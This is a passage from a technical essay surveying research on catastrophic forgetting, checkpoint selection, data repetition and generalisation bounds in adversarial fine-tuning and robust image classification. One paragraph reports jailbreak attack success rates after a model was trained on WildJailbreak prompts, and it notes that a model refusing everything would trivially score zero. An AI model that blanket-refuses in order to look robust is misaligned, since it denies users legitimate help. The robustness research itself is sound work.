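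The first test used a small network that could recognise both digits and clothing. Fine-tuning trained it to tell odd digits from even ones, and forgetting was measured by how much worse it became at recognising clothing. Across reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, forward KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting.

| Measure of change | Share of variation in forgetting explained |
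|---|---|
| Forward KL | 96% |
| Reverse KL | 93% |
| Weights, best of three measures | 58% |
| Internal activity, better of two measures | 55% |

In language models with 3 billion parameters, forward KL explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their measurements.

The same idea may explain why models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning in these experiments. Suppose a model answers "4" to a sum 60% of the time, "four" 30% of the time and "5" 10% of the time. Rewarding every correct answer can eliminate "5" and leave the other two in their original ratio, which gives a reverse KL of 0.11 from the original model. Supervised training on "4" alone pushes the model towards giving only that answer, which would also make it always right but give a reverse KL of 0.51.

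Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 reaches the perfect solution that has the smallest reverse KL of all perfect solutions. They also built a supervised training set for the digit task that kept divergence as low as possible, and the network trained on it forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the outputs a model learns matter more than the training method.

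*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. In its simplified simulations, however, which method forgot more depended on the starting model. Supervised training could preserve more when the model began with a single cluster of likely outputs, while reinforcement learning preserved more when there were several. Reinforcement learning can also have side effects. PaLM2-S* lost much of its copying performance even though it was trained with a reward of 0 or 1.

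Other results raise doubts about measuring divergence on the new task. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation* compared KL divergence with forgetting in two language models. After training on the invented news, models with larger divergence tended to forget more, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.54. After training on biomedical articles, three of the four correlations were negative, between −0.40 and −0.55. Each correlation came from only six fine-tuned models, so it would need to exceed about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant. These results neither refute the rule nor support relying on it.

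*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why the rule might fail. It proves that divergence measured on the old task limits how much performance on that task can change:

$$|\text{change in average reward}|\le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\text{KL}}}.$$

Here $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ the length of the output in tokens, and $\bar D_{\text{KL}}$ the average divergence per token. Staying close to the starting model on the new task prevents forgetting only if the old and new inputs are similar enough. The limit is also loose for long outputs. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an average divergence of 0.02, the reward can fall by at most 10 percentage points for a one-token answer, but the limit for a 100-token answer is 100 points.

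Adding a KL divergence penalty to the training objective has also had mixed results. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that a moderate penalty, combined with training on some general data, almost eliminated forgetting and only slightly reduced learning. In the experiment with invented news, a penalty without general data barely helped Qwen-2.5-7B, whose mathematics score still fell to 27.57%. The general data may explain the difference, since it makes the training inputs more like those of the old tasks.

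### CLIP after adversarial fine-tuning

*Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning* fine-tuned CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures, on Tiny-ImageNet with and without attacks, then tested it on that dataset and 15 others. Adversarial fine-tuning moved the model's weights further than ordinary fine-tuning did and reduced its accuracy on unaltered images more.

| Model | Unaltered images, Tiny-ImageNet | Unaltered images, all 16 datasets | Attacked images, all 16 datasets |
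|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 56.03% | 59.98% | 17.38% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.59% | 54.76% | 13.79% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 48.83% | 46.99% | 26.96% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning with KL penalties | 46.87% | 55.71% | 31.95% |

*Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* calls the loss of accuracy overfitting. That description fits ordinary fine-tuning, which improved accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet but reduced it on average on the other datasets. It fits adversarial fine-tuning less well, because accuracy on unaltered images fell on almost every dataset, including Tiny-ImageNet, while robust accuracy rose on 14 of the 15 other datasets. The model had learned some resistance to attacks that carried over to new kinds of images.

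The larger movement in weights is inconclusive, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that such measures predict forgetting poorly. The penalties are more informative. One, which penalised divergence from the original CLIP's outputs on attacked images, on its own raised average accuracy on unaltered images from 46.99% to 58.28%. Most of the loss was therefore avoidable without losing robustness. But all these models were trained on the same number of images, so the comparison cannot show whether a larger training set would have reduced the loss.

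### Forgetting without overfitting

One can object that a drop in performance on an unrelated task is not overfitting. Copying strings is not a new example of resisting false arithmetic, so failing at it does not directly measure how well the model has learned to resist.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) supports this objection with a mathematical model in which fine-tuning mixes old and new behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning on new data alone, the share of old behaviour shrinks towards zero even with unlimited new data, so the forgetting does not depend on overfitting a finite sample. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the training data shows the old behaviour, the best solution retains exactly that share of it. Real models will not follow so simple a formula, but it agrees with the Manacá results, in which the proportion of general data mattered even though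 the refusals stayed the same.

Forgetting alone could explain any single fall in copying, but it would not explain why copying dropped later with the larger dataset. A fall in copying is therefore a sign of possible overfitting, but it counts as evidence only when compared across dataset sizes.

### Choosing a checkpoint with several measures

A developer who wants robustness without serious side effects can set a limit on how far each diagnostic may fall, then choose the checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) with the highest held-out robust accuracy among those within the limits. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation* uses a similar rule to choose between models trained at different learning rates. It selects the model that learned the most about the new documents among those that lost no more than about 5 points on any of three benchmarks.

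Tracking more diagnostics makes it more likely that one of them will fall by chance. If each of five independent diagnostics had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 23%. Requiring a fall to persist over several checkpoints reduces this risk.

A measure that works well for choosing among saved checkpoints may be a poor signal for ending a run. In experiments on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets, Apicella and colleagues found that no criterion was always best. When they completed every run before choosing a checkpoint, the measure they ultimately cared about often worked at least as well as validation loss. That advantage often disappeared when they stopped a run after the criterion had failed to improve for a set number of epochs. In adversarial fine-tuning, saving checkpoints past the first warning sign is therefore safer than stopping immediately.

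The choice of checkpoint can matter a great deal. *Command-V* (2025) reports training a small add-on for a Llama model on 10,000 prompts from WildJailbreak. The success rate of 2,000 test attacks fell from 31.30% to 5.65% at an intermediate checkpoint, but was 12.20% at the end of training. With so many test attacks, sampling error cannot explain the difference between the last two rates. However, the lower rate alone doesn't make the intermediate checkpoint better, because a model that refuses everything would score zero.

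Reporting the same score that was used to choose a checkpoint makes the result look too good, because the highest score partly reflects luck on those particular questions. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this effect in 75 ordinary fine-tuning runs. They split the test questions in half and picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half, but by only 0.05 points on the other.

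Chang and colleagues found that checkpoints selected by validation loss were on average 0.76 points less accurate than the final ones. When they selected by validation accuracy, using about 300 validation examples instead of 32 improved the result by 0.32 points, but this was still not enough to show a clear gain over the final checkpoint. Their runs involved no attacks and had no collapse like the one in copying, so early stopping could help less.

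The same bias affects diagnostics. If a developer rejects every checkpoint that loses more than 5 points on a benchmark, the reported loss on that benchmark will be small because of the selection. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation* reports results on the three benchmarks it used for selection and on four it did not, which give a fairer picture of the side effects. Developers can also guard against the bias by splitting each diagnostic's questions into one set for choosing the checkpoint and another for reporting the result. In the 2023 experiment, the hand-written attacks nearly served as a separate reporting set, because the researchers had used other diagnostics to choose the checkpoints saved after 800 updates.

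## Updates, repeated examples and dataset size

A developer who replaces 2,000 training attacks with 30,000 never changes the number of attacks alone. Either the model trains on each attack less often, or training takes longer. If each of $S$ updates uses a batch of $B$ examples from a set of $N$, the number of passes through the set is

$$E=\frac{S\times B}{N}.$$

In the size study, Freeman and colleagues trained on every set for 2,000 updates but do not report the batch size $B$. If $B$ were 32, the model would have made 128 passes through the set of 500 attacks, 32 through the set of 2,000, 8 through the set of 8,000 and about 2 through the set of 30,000.

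### Three ways to compare dataset sizes

Training on each dataset for the same number of updates, as in the size study, shows whether a fixed amount of computing is better used on new examples or on repeats. But if the smaller dataset does worse, the cause could be less variety or more repetition, because the two change together.

Giving every set the same number of passes keeps repetition constant, but a set of 30,000 examples then needs 15 times as many updates as a set of 2,000. This design shows what a developer gains by adding data while keeping the number of passes fixed. Some of the gain may come from longer training alone, and a side effect that grows with every update would look like harm from the extra data.

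A developer can also train on each set until performance peaks and compare the best checkpoints. This comes closest to showing what each set can achieve, if the runs are long enough for the model trained on the largest set to peak. It doesn't show when problems begin, and the result depends on which measurement the developer uses to choose the checkpoints.

The learning rate complicates all three designs. Many training runs lower it gradually towards the end, so a checkpoint from halfway through a long run is not equivalent to the end of a short one. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) separates the effect of the learning rate schedule from that of further training. It first compares runs with different schedules after the same amount of training, then measures the effect of training for longer. When data was repeated many times, the schedule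 made little difference, and further training raised the loss on new text from the same source.

The learning rate schedule also affects how many times examples can be repeated before a model overfits. In the pretraining experiments of *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), validation loss began to rise after fewer repetitions when the learning rate started to fall earlier, and after the most repetitions when it stayed constant. This may be because a low rate lets the model fit repeated examples more closely. Freeman and colleagues set the decay rate to zero, so their learning rate presumably stayed constant after the warm-up in all four runs.

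### The timing of the drop in copying

The passes formula shows how often the model had trained on each attack by the time its copying accuracy dropped.

| | 2,000 attacks | 30,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Update at which copying dropped | about 1,000 | about 1,500 |
| Passes by then, for any batch size $B$ | $B/2$ | $B/20$ |
| Passes with a batch of 16 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Passes with a batch of 128 | 64 | 6.4 |

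When copying dropped, the model had made ten times as many passes through the smaller set as through the larger one, whatever the batch size. With a batch smaller than 20, it would not have finished even one pass through the larger set, so repetition of individual attacks could not have caused the drop on that set.

With 30,000 attacks, the drop was delayed by 500 updates, which is close to the zero delay expected if the number of updates alone determined its timing. If repetition alone had determined it, the delay would have been about 14,000 updates, putting the drop near update 15,000, long after the run ended. The actual delay was less than 4% of that.

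If the timing of the drop follows a power of dataset size, these figures give an exponent of about 0.15. An exponent of 1 would mean that only repetition matters, and 0 that only the number of updates does. Doubling the number of attacks would then delay the drop by about 11%. The same curve puts the drop near update 810 for the set of 500 and near update 1,230 for the set of 8,000. Anyone with the original training records could check these estimates.

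This estimate of the exponent comes from two approximate points. If each were off by 100 updates, the exponent could be between 0.09 and 0.21, and chance differences between training runs could widen that range. Even so, only a very large error would bring the exponent close to 1.

The calculation counts repeats of individual attacks, but the model may have overfitted to what the attacks have in common. There were only 100 possible sums, so by update 1,000 the model had trained on each sum about $10B$ times on average, whichever set it was using. Any style of argument that recurs throughout the attacks would also have been repeated regardless of the set. Adding more attacks from the same generator does not reduce this kind of repetition, so its effects would look like effects of the number of updates.

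### Why more updates can widen the generalisation gap

Learning theory gives a reason to expect performance on new data to get worse with more updates and improve with more examples. The argument starts from how much a trained model would change if one training example were different.

Suppose two training runs start from the same weights and draw examples in the same order, one per update, from two datasets that differ in a single example. Each update has a $1/N$ chance of drawing that example. When it is drawn, the two runs make different updates, which can increase the distance between their weights by at most $2\alpha L$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $L$ is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the weights.

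At every other update, both runs train on the same example. If the loss is smooth and convex, meaning bowl-shaped, and the learning rate is small enough, these updates do not push the weights further apart. After $S$ updates, the expected distance between the two sets of weights is therefore at most $2\alpha LS/N$, and their losses on any input differ by at most

$$\frac{2\alpha L^2S}{N}.$$

A training method is uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the expected loss on any input by at most a fixed amount. That amount limits the expected generalisation gap, because a model that barely depends on any one example cannot do much better on its training examples than on new ones.

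With one example per update, $S/N$ is the number of passes through the dataset. For ordinary training, this limit therefore depends on how many times each example is repeated, so 15 times as much data allows 15 times as many updates before the limit reaches the same value.

### A stability bound for adversarial training

When training searches for a new attack at every update, a slight difference in weights can change which attack is strongest, so two nearly identical models may train on different versions of the same input. Their weights can then move apart even when both runs draw the same example.

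Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, proved a bound that includes this effect. For a convex loss and sufficiently small learning rates, the expected generalisation gap $G$ satisfies

$$G\le 2L\,A\left(\frac{L}{N}+L_z(\epsilon+\Delta\epsilon)\right).$$

- $L$ is the limit on how fast the loss changes with the weights, as above.
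- $L_z$ limits how much the gradient, which sets the direction of each update, changes when the input changes.
- $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make to an input.
- $\Delta\epsilon$ allows for a training attack that falls short of the strongest possible one.
- $A$ is the sum of the learning rates used at all $S$ updates, so it grows with every update.

More data shrinks $L/N$ but does not affect $L_z(\epsilon+\Delta\epsilon)$. Even with unlimited examples, the bound grows with the number of updates. If the attacker cannot change anything, $\epsilon$ and $\Delta\epsilon$ are zero and only the ordinary bound remains.

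If the two terms in the brackets are equal with 2,000 examples, increasing the set to 30,000 cuts the data term to a fifteenth but reduces the total by only 47%. Unlimited data would reduce the total by 50%.

Xiao and colleagues also derive a best stopping point by balancing this bound against the benefit of further training. With a constant learning rate and the strongest possible attacks, it is

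$$S^*=\frac{D}{\alpha\sqrt{2LL_z\epsilon+2L^2/N}},$$

where $D$ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. In ordinary training, 15 times as much data would move this point 3.9 times later. In the example with equal terms, it would move only 1.4 times later.

That is close to the factor of 1.5 in the timing of the copying drop, but setting the terms equal was arbitrary. The bound also doesn't describe the arithmetic experiment well. Freeman and colleagues fixed their attacks before training, so the bound's term for searching for new attacks doesn't apply. Their diagnostic also measured copying, whereas the bound concerns new attacked inputs from the same source.

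An upper bound can also be far larger than the actual gap. Xiao and colleagues partly address this by constructing cases in which the distance between the two runs' weights grows at least in proportion to $L_z\epsilon\alpha\sqrt{S}+L\alpha S/N$. The attack term therefore reflects real growth in these cases, although the guaranteed growth is slower than in the upper bound. They also prove a similar bound for non-convex losses, which are more realistic for neural networks, if the learning rate shrinks over time.

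*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that uniform stability ignores the distribution of the data. With the same constants, the bound is the same for clear and ambiguous images, so it cannot explain why removing low-quality images ended robust overfitting but removing random ones did not.

Changing the training method can remove the term in the bound that remains as the dataset grows. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, add a penalty for moving the weights away from a reference point, and gradually move that point towards the new weights. Their bound shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, and the method reduced robust overfitting in their image experiments. They conclude that better training can address robust overfitting, but that raising the remaining limit on performance requires more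 data.

*Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) extends the analysis to models trained jointly by a network of computers. Its bound for convex losses also grows with attack strength and the number of updates.

### Repetition in training from scratch

Repeating examples helps in some experiments, although the bounds suggest that it is at best harmless. In *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on generated mathematics problems. They fixed the total number of training examples, counting repeats, and varied how many were distinct.

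In one task, the model had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to a million. The score was the number of divisors from 1 to 100 it could identify after about a billion training examples. In the other task, which used 600 million training examples, the model had to multiply two numbers and give the remainder after division by 67.

| Distinct examples | Divisors identified | Accuracy on remainders |
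|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 21 | 1.6% |
| 5 million | about 38 | 3.8% |
| 25 million | 62 | 40.4% |
| 50 million | 60 | 59.5% |
| 100 million | 37 | 5.4% |
| Unlimited | 27 | 3.0% |

Moderate repetition worked best on both tasks. The smallest sets led to overfitting, while models that rarely or never trained on the same example twice learned slowly or not at all.

The best dataset size also depended on how long the models had trained. In the divisor task, models with 1 or 5 million distinct examples performed best after 30 million training examples (counting repeats), those with 10 million after 150 million, and those with 25 million from 450 million onwards. When dataset sizes are compared at an equal number of updates, the best size can therefore be larger in a longer run.

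Repeating only some of the data helped too. When Charton and Kempe repeated 25 million randomly chosen examples 18 times and used another 150 million once, accuracy on remainders reached 92%.

Repetition may not cause such gains. *Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using the whole dataset in every update. With $B=N$, the formula gives $E=S$, so runs with the same number of updates also make the same number of passes over their data, whatever the dataset size.

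Small sets still led to faster learning. In one task, the input was a list of 20 values, each either 1 or −1, and the network had to learn that the answer was the product of a particular six of them. It succeeded after 1,500 updates when trained on 16,384 examples, but needed more than 2,000 when trained on all 1,048,576 possible inputs.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to chance imbalances in small samples, which make some layers of the network grow faster and so speed up learning in the others. Training on a small set with random labels produced a similar speed-up, and adjusting the layers' initial weights or learning rates removed much of the difference. This mechanism may matter less in fine-tuning, which starts from weights that are already useful.

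### Repetition in supervised fine-tuning

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) used the equal-update design to fine-tune language models on long worked solutions. Every run in the table had 51,200 updates, each on one example. The scores are average accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions.

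| Passes | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B kept its gains after 128 passes, but the smaller Qwen3-4B peaked at eight passes and then lost most of its improvement. Kopiczko and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for one pass through the largest set, so the choice of rate does not explain the advantage of repetition.

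Part of the gain came from the model learning to finish its answers within the length limit. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of them after one pass over the training data and about 89% after 32 passes. Its loss on held-out worked solutions rose substantially over the same period, so stopping when that loss was lowest would have lost much of the improvement.

Kopiczko and colleagues also compared forgetting at equal numbers of updates. Olmo3-7B lost less accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam after repeated passes through 200 examples than after one pass through a larger set. This may be because a model that has memorised 200 worked solutions has little loss left to reduce, so later updates change its weights less, but they did not test this. In the arithmetic experiment, by contrast, side effects tended to appear earlier with smaller sets.

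In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned models on four business tasks and found that repetition stopped being useful sooner. With 5,000 examples, validation loss reached its minimum by about two passes and then rose steadily up to eight, while scores on the trained task held steady or improved.

Replacing repeated passes through 5,000 examples with 10,000 distinct ones lowered validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. The best number of passes stayed near two even with 15,000 examples, so the best number of updates roughly tripled along with the dataset. The match is approximate because the larger sets were tested only at one, two and four passes. In these runs, repetition largely determined when validation loss began to rise, which was not true of the drop in copying in the arithmetic experiment.

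Side effects also grew with longer training. On one task, the share of general instructions that Qwen3-8B followed fell from 73% after two passes over the data to 34% after eight. But the eight-pass run also had four times as many updates, so the drop could be due to repeated examples, more updates, or both.

A further test suggests that the learning rate contributed. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes on the same task with a constant learning rate instead of a falling one. Validation loss was almost the same (0.13 and 0.14), but the model followed only 15% of instructions with the constant rate, compared with 39% with the falling rate. They ran this test only once. If the result holds more widely, the constant rate in the arithmetic experiment may have made its side effects worse.

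Overfitting to repeated data does not always worsen a model's performance on other text. In *Selecting Repetition Counts*, loss rose on new text from the repeated source but not on new general text.

The safe number of passes varies by model and task. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) describes earlier pretraining research in which about four repetitions were as useful as new data. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), models tolerated up to 64 repetitions. *Repetition Mismatch* also warns against choosing a data mixture in a short trial and using it in a much longer run. If the supply of examples stays the same, the longer run repeats them more often, and the best mixture may change.

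### Repetition in reinforcement learning

Repeating an example has a different effect in reinforcement learning because the model writes new answers each time, so it may train on different text for the same problem.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested repetition on mathematics problems, again with a reward of 0 or 1. They kept the total amount of training and the mix of difficulty the same, and repeated smaller subsets more often. Performance on new problems did not fall significantly when the model trained on each problem up to 25 times, but the model showed clear signs of overfitting at 100 times.

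If the batch size was 25 or more, the model in the arithmetic experiment would have trained on each attack in the 500-attack set at least 100 times. Its held-out accuracy was still about the same as with 30,000 attacks. Repetition may cause less overfitting with one-digit sums than with harder mathematics, particularly when the held-out attacks closely resemble the training attacks.

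## How much data robust image classifiers need

In the arithmetic experiment, training on 500 attacks gave about the same held-out accuracy as training on 30,000. Robust image classifiers need far more data. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are enough for a network to classify more than 99% of new, unaltered images correctly, but the most robust networks on that task trained on hundreds of millions of images and still misclassify about a quarter of attacked images.

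Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust classification has a higher sample complexity than standard classification, meaning that it takes more training examples to reach a given error on new data. Their CIFAR-10 network resisted nearly every attack on its training images, but its accuracy on test images was about 87% without an attack and 47% with one. They also proved that robust classification can require more examples even when the data is very simple.

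### Two overlapping classes

In their model, each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers and belongs to one of two equally common classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The inputs scatter around the centre of their class:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g.$$

Here $\theta$ is the centre of class $+1$, $-\theta$ is the centre of class $-1$, and $g$ is standard normal noise, independent in each coordinate. The model assumes that $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$, so its entries have a typical size of 1, and that $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$. When $d$ is large, the noise can hide the difference between the classes in any single coordinate, but not across all $d$ coordinates.

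The learner averages its $n$ training examples after flipping the sign of those from class $-1$:

$$w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i.$$

This average estimates $\theta$. The learner then assigns a new input to class $+1$ if $w\cdot x$ is positive and to class $-1$ otherwise. If $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$, the error on unaltered inputs is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\theta}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right).$$

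With a single example, $w\cdot\theta$ is about $d$ and the length $\|w\|_2$ is about $\sigma\sqrt d$, because most of $w$ is noise. The fraction $w\cdot\theta/(\sigma\|w\|_2)$ is then about $\sqrt d/\sigma^2$. If $\sigma=c\,d^{1/4}$, that equals $1/c^2$ in any dimension, so one example gives an error below 1% when $c$ is small enough.

Now let an attacker change every coordinate by up to $\epsilon$. The most damaging change pushes each coordinate against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The robust error is therefore

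$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\theta-\epsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right).$$

The noise in $w$ largely cancels out in $w\cdot\theta$, but it adds up in $\|w\|_1$. With $n$ examples, the noise in each weight has size $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so while noise dominates, $\|w\|_1$ is about $0.8\,d\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. The attacker's effect stays below $w\cdot\theta\approx d$ only if

$$n > 0.64\,\epsilon^2\sigma^2 = 0.64\,c^2\epsilon^2\sqrt d.$$

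For a fixed attack strength, the number of examples needed for robustness must grow with $\sqrt d$, although one example is enough for ordinary accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough when $\epsilon$ is between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$. Against weaker attacks, one example is enough for robustness too.

### A case with numbers

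This example uses $d=10{,}000$, entries of $\theta$ equal to 1 or −1, $\sigma=6$ and $\epsilon=0.5$. The attack is stronger than the theorem covers, but the error formulas still apply and give the following typical errors.

| Training examples | Error on unaltered inputs | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 92% |
| 9 | under 0.1% | 22% |
| 16 | under 0.1% | 0.6% |

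A developer who measured only ordinary accuracy would see no reason to collect a second example.

When the dimension $d$ rises from 10,000 to a million and $\sigma$ increases in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, one training example still gives an ordinary error of 0.3%, but the number needed for a robust error below 1% rises from about 15 to about 90. That is a sixfold increase, while $\sqrt d$ grew tenfold. The number needed grows exactly in proportion to $\sqrt d$ only in the limit of large $d$, because at lower dimensions the noise in each new input takes up more of the safety margin.

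### Why a better learning method does not help

Averaging is a simple method, so one might hope that a cleverer one would need less data. Schmidt and colleagues rule this out for learners with no prior knowledge of $\theta$. They draw the entries of $\theta$ from a standard normal distribution and set $\sigma=c_1d^{1/4}$. If

$$n\le c_2\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d},$$

then every learning method has an expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$, however much computing power it uses. Always giving the same answer has an error of one half.

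The proof uses the best possible estimate of $\theta$ from the $n$ examples. The attacker subtracts this estimate from inputs of class $+1$ and adds it to inputs of class $-1$. Given the training examples, both classes are then centred on zero, so no classifier can tell them apart. The attacker may make this change as long as no entry of the estimate exceeds $\epsilon$ in absolute value. With few examples, every entry of the estimate is close to zero, so the change is allowed. The factor $\log d$ appears because the largest of $d$ random entries is somewhat larger than a typical one.

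The theorem describes how the number of examples needed grows with $d$, but it is a poor guide to the actual number. For $\sigma$ up to $d^{1/4}/32$, the paper guarantees success with $64\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples, which is 400 for $d=10{,}000$ and $\epsilon=\tfrac14$. With so little noise, the error formula above gives a negligible robust error after a single example. The lower bound is loose in the other direction. It shows that $n$ examples are too few only when $n\le\epsilon^2\sigma^2/(8\log d)$. With $\sigma=d^{1/4}$ and $\epsilon=\tfrac14$, it does not show that even one example is too few until $d$ reaches nearly four million, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 dimensions.

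### The kind of data matters

Schmidt and colleagues also studied data in which every coordinate is 1 or −1 and agrees with its class slightly more often than not. Again, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but a linear classifier needs many more for robustness. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example to be robust too.

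Handwritten digits in MNIST are almost black and white, so they resemble this case. Networks with a built-in rounding step needed significantly fewer MNIST images to become robust. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colour photographs have many intermediate values.

To measure the effect of dataset size on real images, they trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with each subset containing the smaller ones. For each subset size, they kept the best result across several training attacks and, in some cases, network sizes. On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took significantly more images than reaching it without an attack. The difference was clearest on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images. There, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

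Robust overfitting may account for some of the 40-point gap on CIFAR-10, since researchers had not yet documented it and did not routinely stop training early. The SVHN curves are better evidence for a shortage of data, because robust accuracy kept rising after ordinary accuracy had leveled off.

### When more data makes ordinary performance worse

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Two papers from 2020 show that more data does not always remove this drop, which suggests that a shortage of data is not the only reason for it.

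Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, compare the loss of a robust and an ordinary classifier on unaltered inputs. They use two Gaussian classes again, but with weights of limited size and a loss of $-y\,(w\cdot x)$, which rewards a classifier for being far on the right side. Suppose every coordinate of the class centre equals $\mu$. The attack strength then determines what more data does:

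- If $\epsilon<\mu$, the gap between the two classifiers first widens as the training set grows, then narrows towards zero.
- If $\epsilon>\mu$, the gap widens with every added example and never closes.

Robust training should ignore any coordinate whose average in the training data is smaller than $\epsilon$, since the attacker can cancel it. In a small sample, noise often pushes the average above $\epsilon$, so the classifier keeps the coordinate. With more data, the average approaches its true mean $\mu$. If $\mu$ is below $\epsilon$, the classifier then drops the coordinate, even though it helps classify unaltered inputs.

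Even against a weaker attack, the widening phase can be long. With $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=2$, the theorem guarantees that the gap keeps growing up to about 18 training examples for $\epsilon=0.9$ and about 36 for $\epsilon=0.99$. The phase becomes arbitrarily long as $\epsilon$ approaches $\mu$.

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) report in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* that more training data can raise a robust classifier's loss on unaltered inputs, depending on the attack strength $\epsilon$. Against weak attacks, the loss falls steadily as data is added. When $\epsilon$ is close to $\mu$ but below it, the loss falls, rises and falls again. When $\epsilon$ is at least $\mu$, the loss eventually rises with every added example.

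The middle regime is doubtful. With one coordinate, robust training should choose the largest positive weight if the training average exceeds $\epsilon$, the largest negative weight if it is below $-\epsilon$, and zero otherwise. When $\epsilon<\mu$, more data makes the positive weight more likely and the negative one less likely, so the loss should keep falling as data is added. The same calculation confirms, however, that the loss eventually rises when $\epsilon>\mu$.

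This loss can also change while the number of correct answers stays the same, so Min and colleagues built a second model in which they count errors directly. Its points lie in pairs, one just above a line and one just below. To resist a strong attack on one point, the classifier must move its boundary past the opposite point, which it then misclassifies if that point is not in the training set. With a strong enough attack, more training data always lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

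These results do not contradict Schmidt and colleagues, who studied robust error, and they depend on attacks strong enough to erase or reverse the evidence for the correct class. Most attacks in image benchmarks are weaker, since people can still recognise most of the altered images.

Robust networks trained on more images have tended to lose less accuracy on unaltered images, although they have also become larger. Schmidt and colleagues' network scored about 87% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images in 2018. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average of 93.65% for the ten most robust networks. The best ordinary network still scores higher, at 99.50%.

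### Unlabelled and synthetic images

The simple model suggests that people don't have to label the extra data. In the example with 10,000 dimensions, one labelled input was enough to classify new inputs with 0.3% error. A developer could use that classifier to label a few dozen further inputs, then average them all to estimate where the classes lie. Almost every label would be right, and the average would be accurate enough for robustness.

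Carmon and colleagues applied this idea to photographs in 2019. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists their CIFAR-10 network at 59.53% robust accuracy against AutoAttack.

Suitable unlabelled photographs eventually run out, so researchers turned to image generators, which learn from a dataset and can then produce any number of similar images. By 2023, developers had trained classifiers on as many as 50 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, a thousand times the number in the original training set, and reached a robust accuracy of 70.69%. A change to the network's design raised this to 71.07%. On CIFAR-100, the leading network on RobustBench was also trained on 50 million synthetic images, but its robust accuracy is only 42.67%.

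### A formula for model size, data and quality

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested the limits of this approach by training networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on synthetic CIFAR-10 images from seven generator settings. Four of the settings supplied training sets of 5, 10, 30, 70 and 100 million images, and the other three supplied only the sizes up to 30 million. With rare exceptions, each network trained on each image once.

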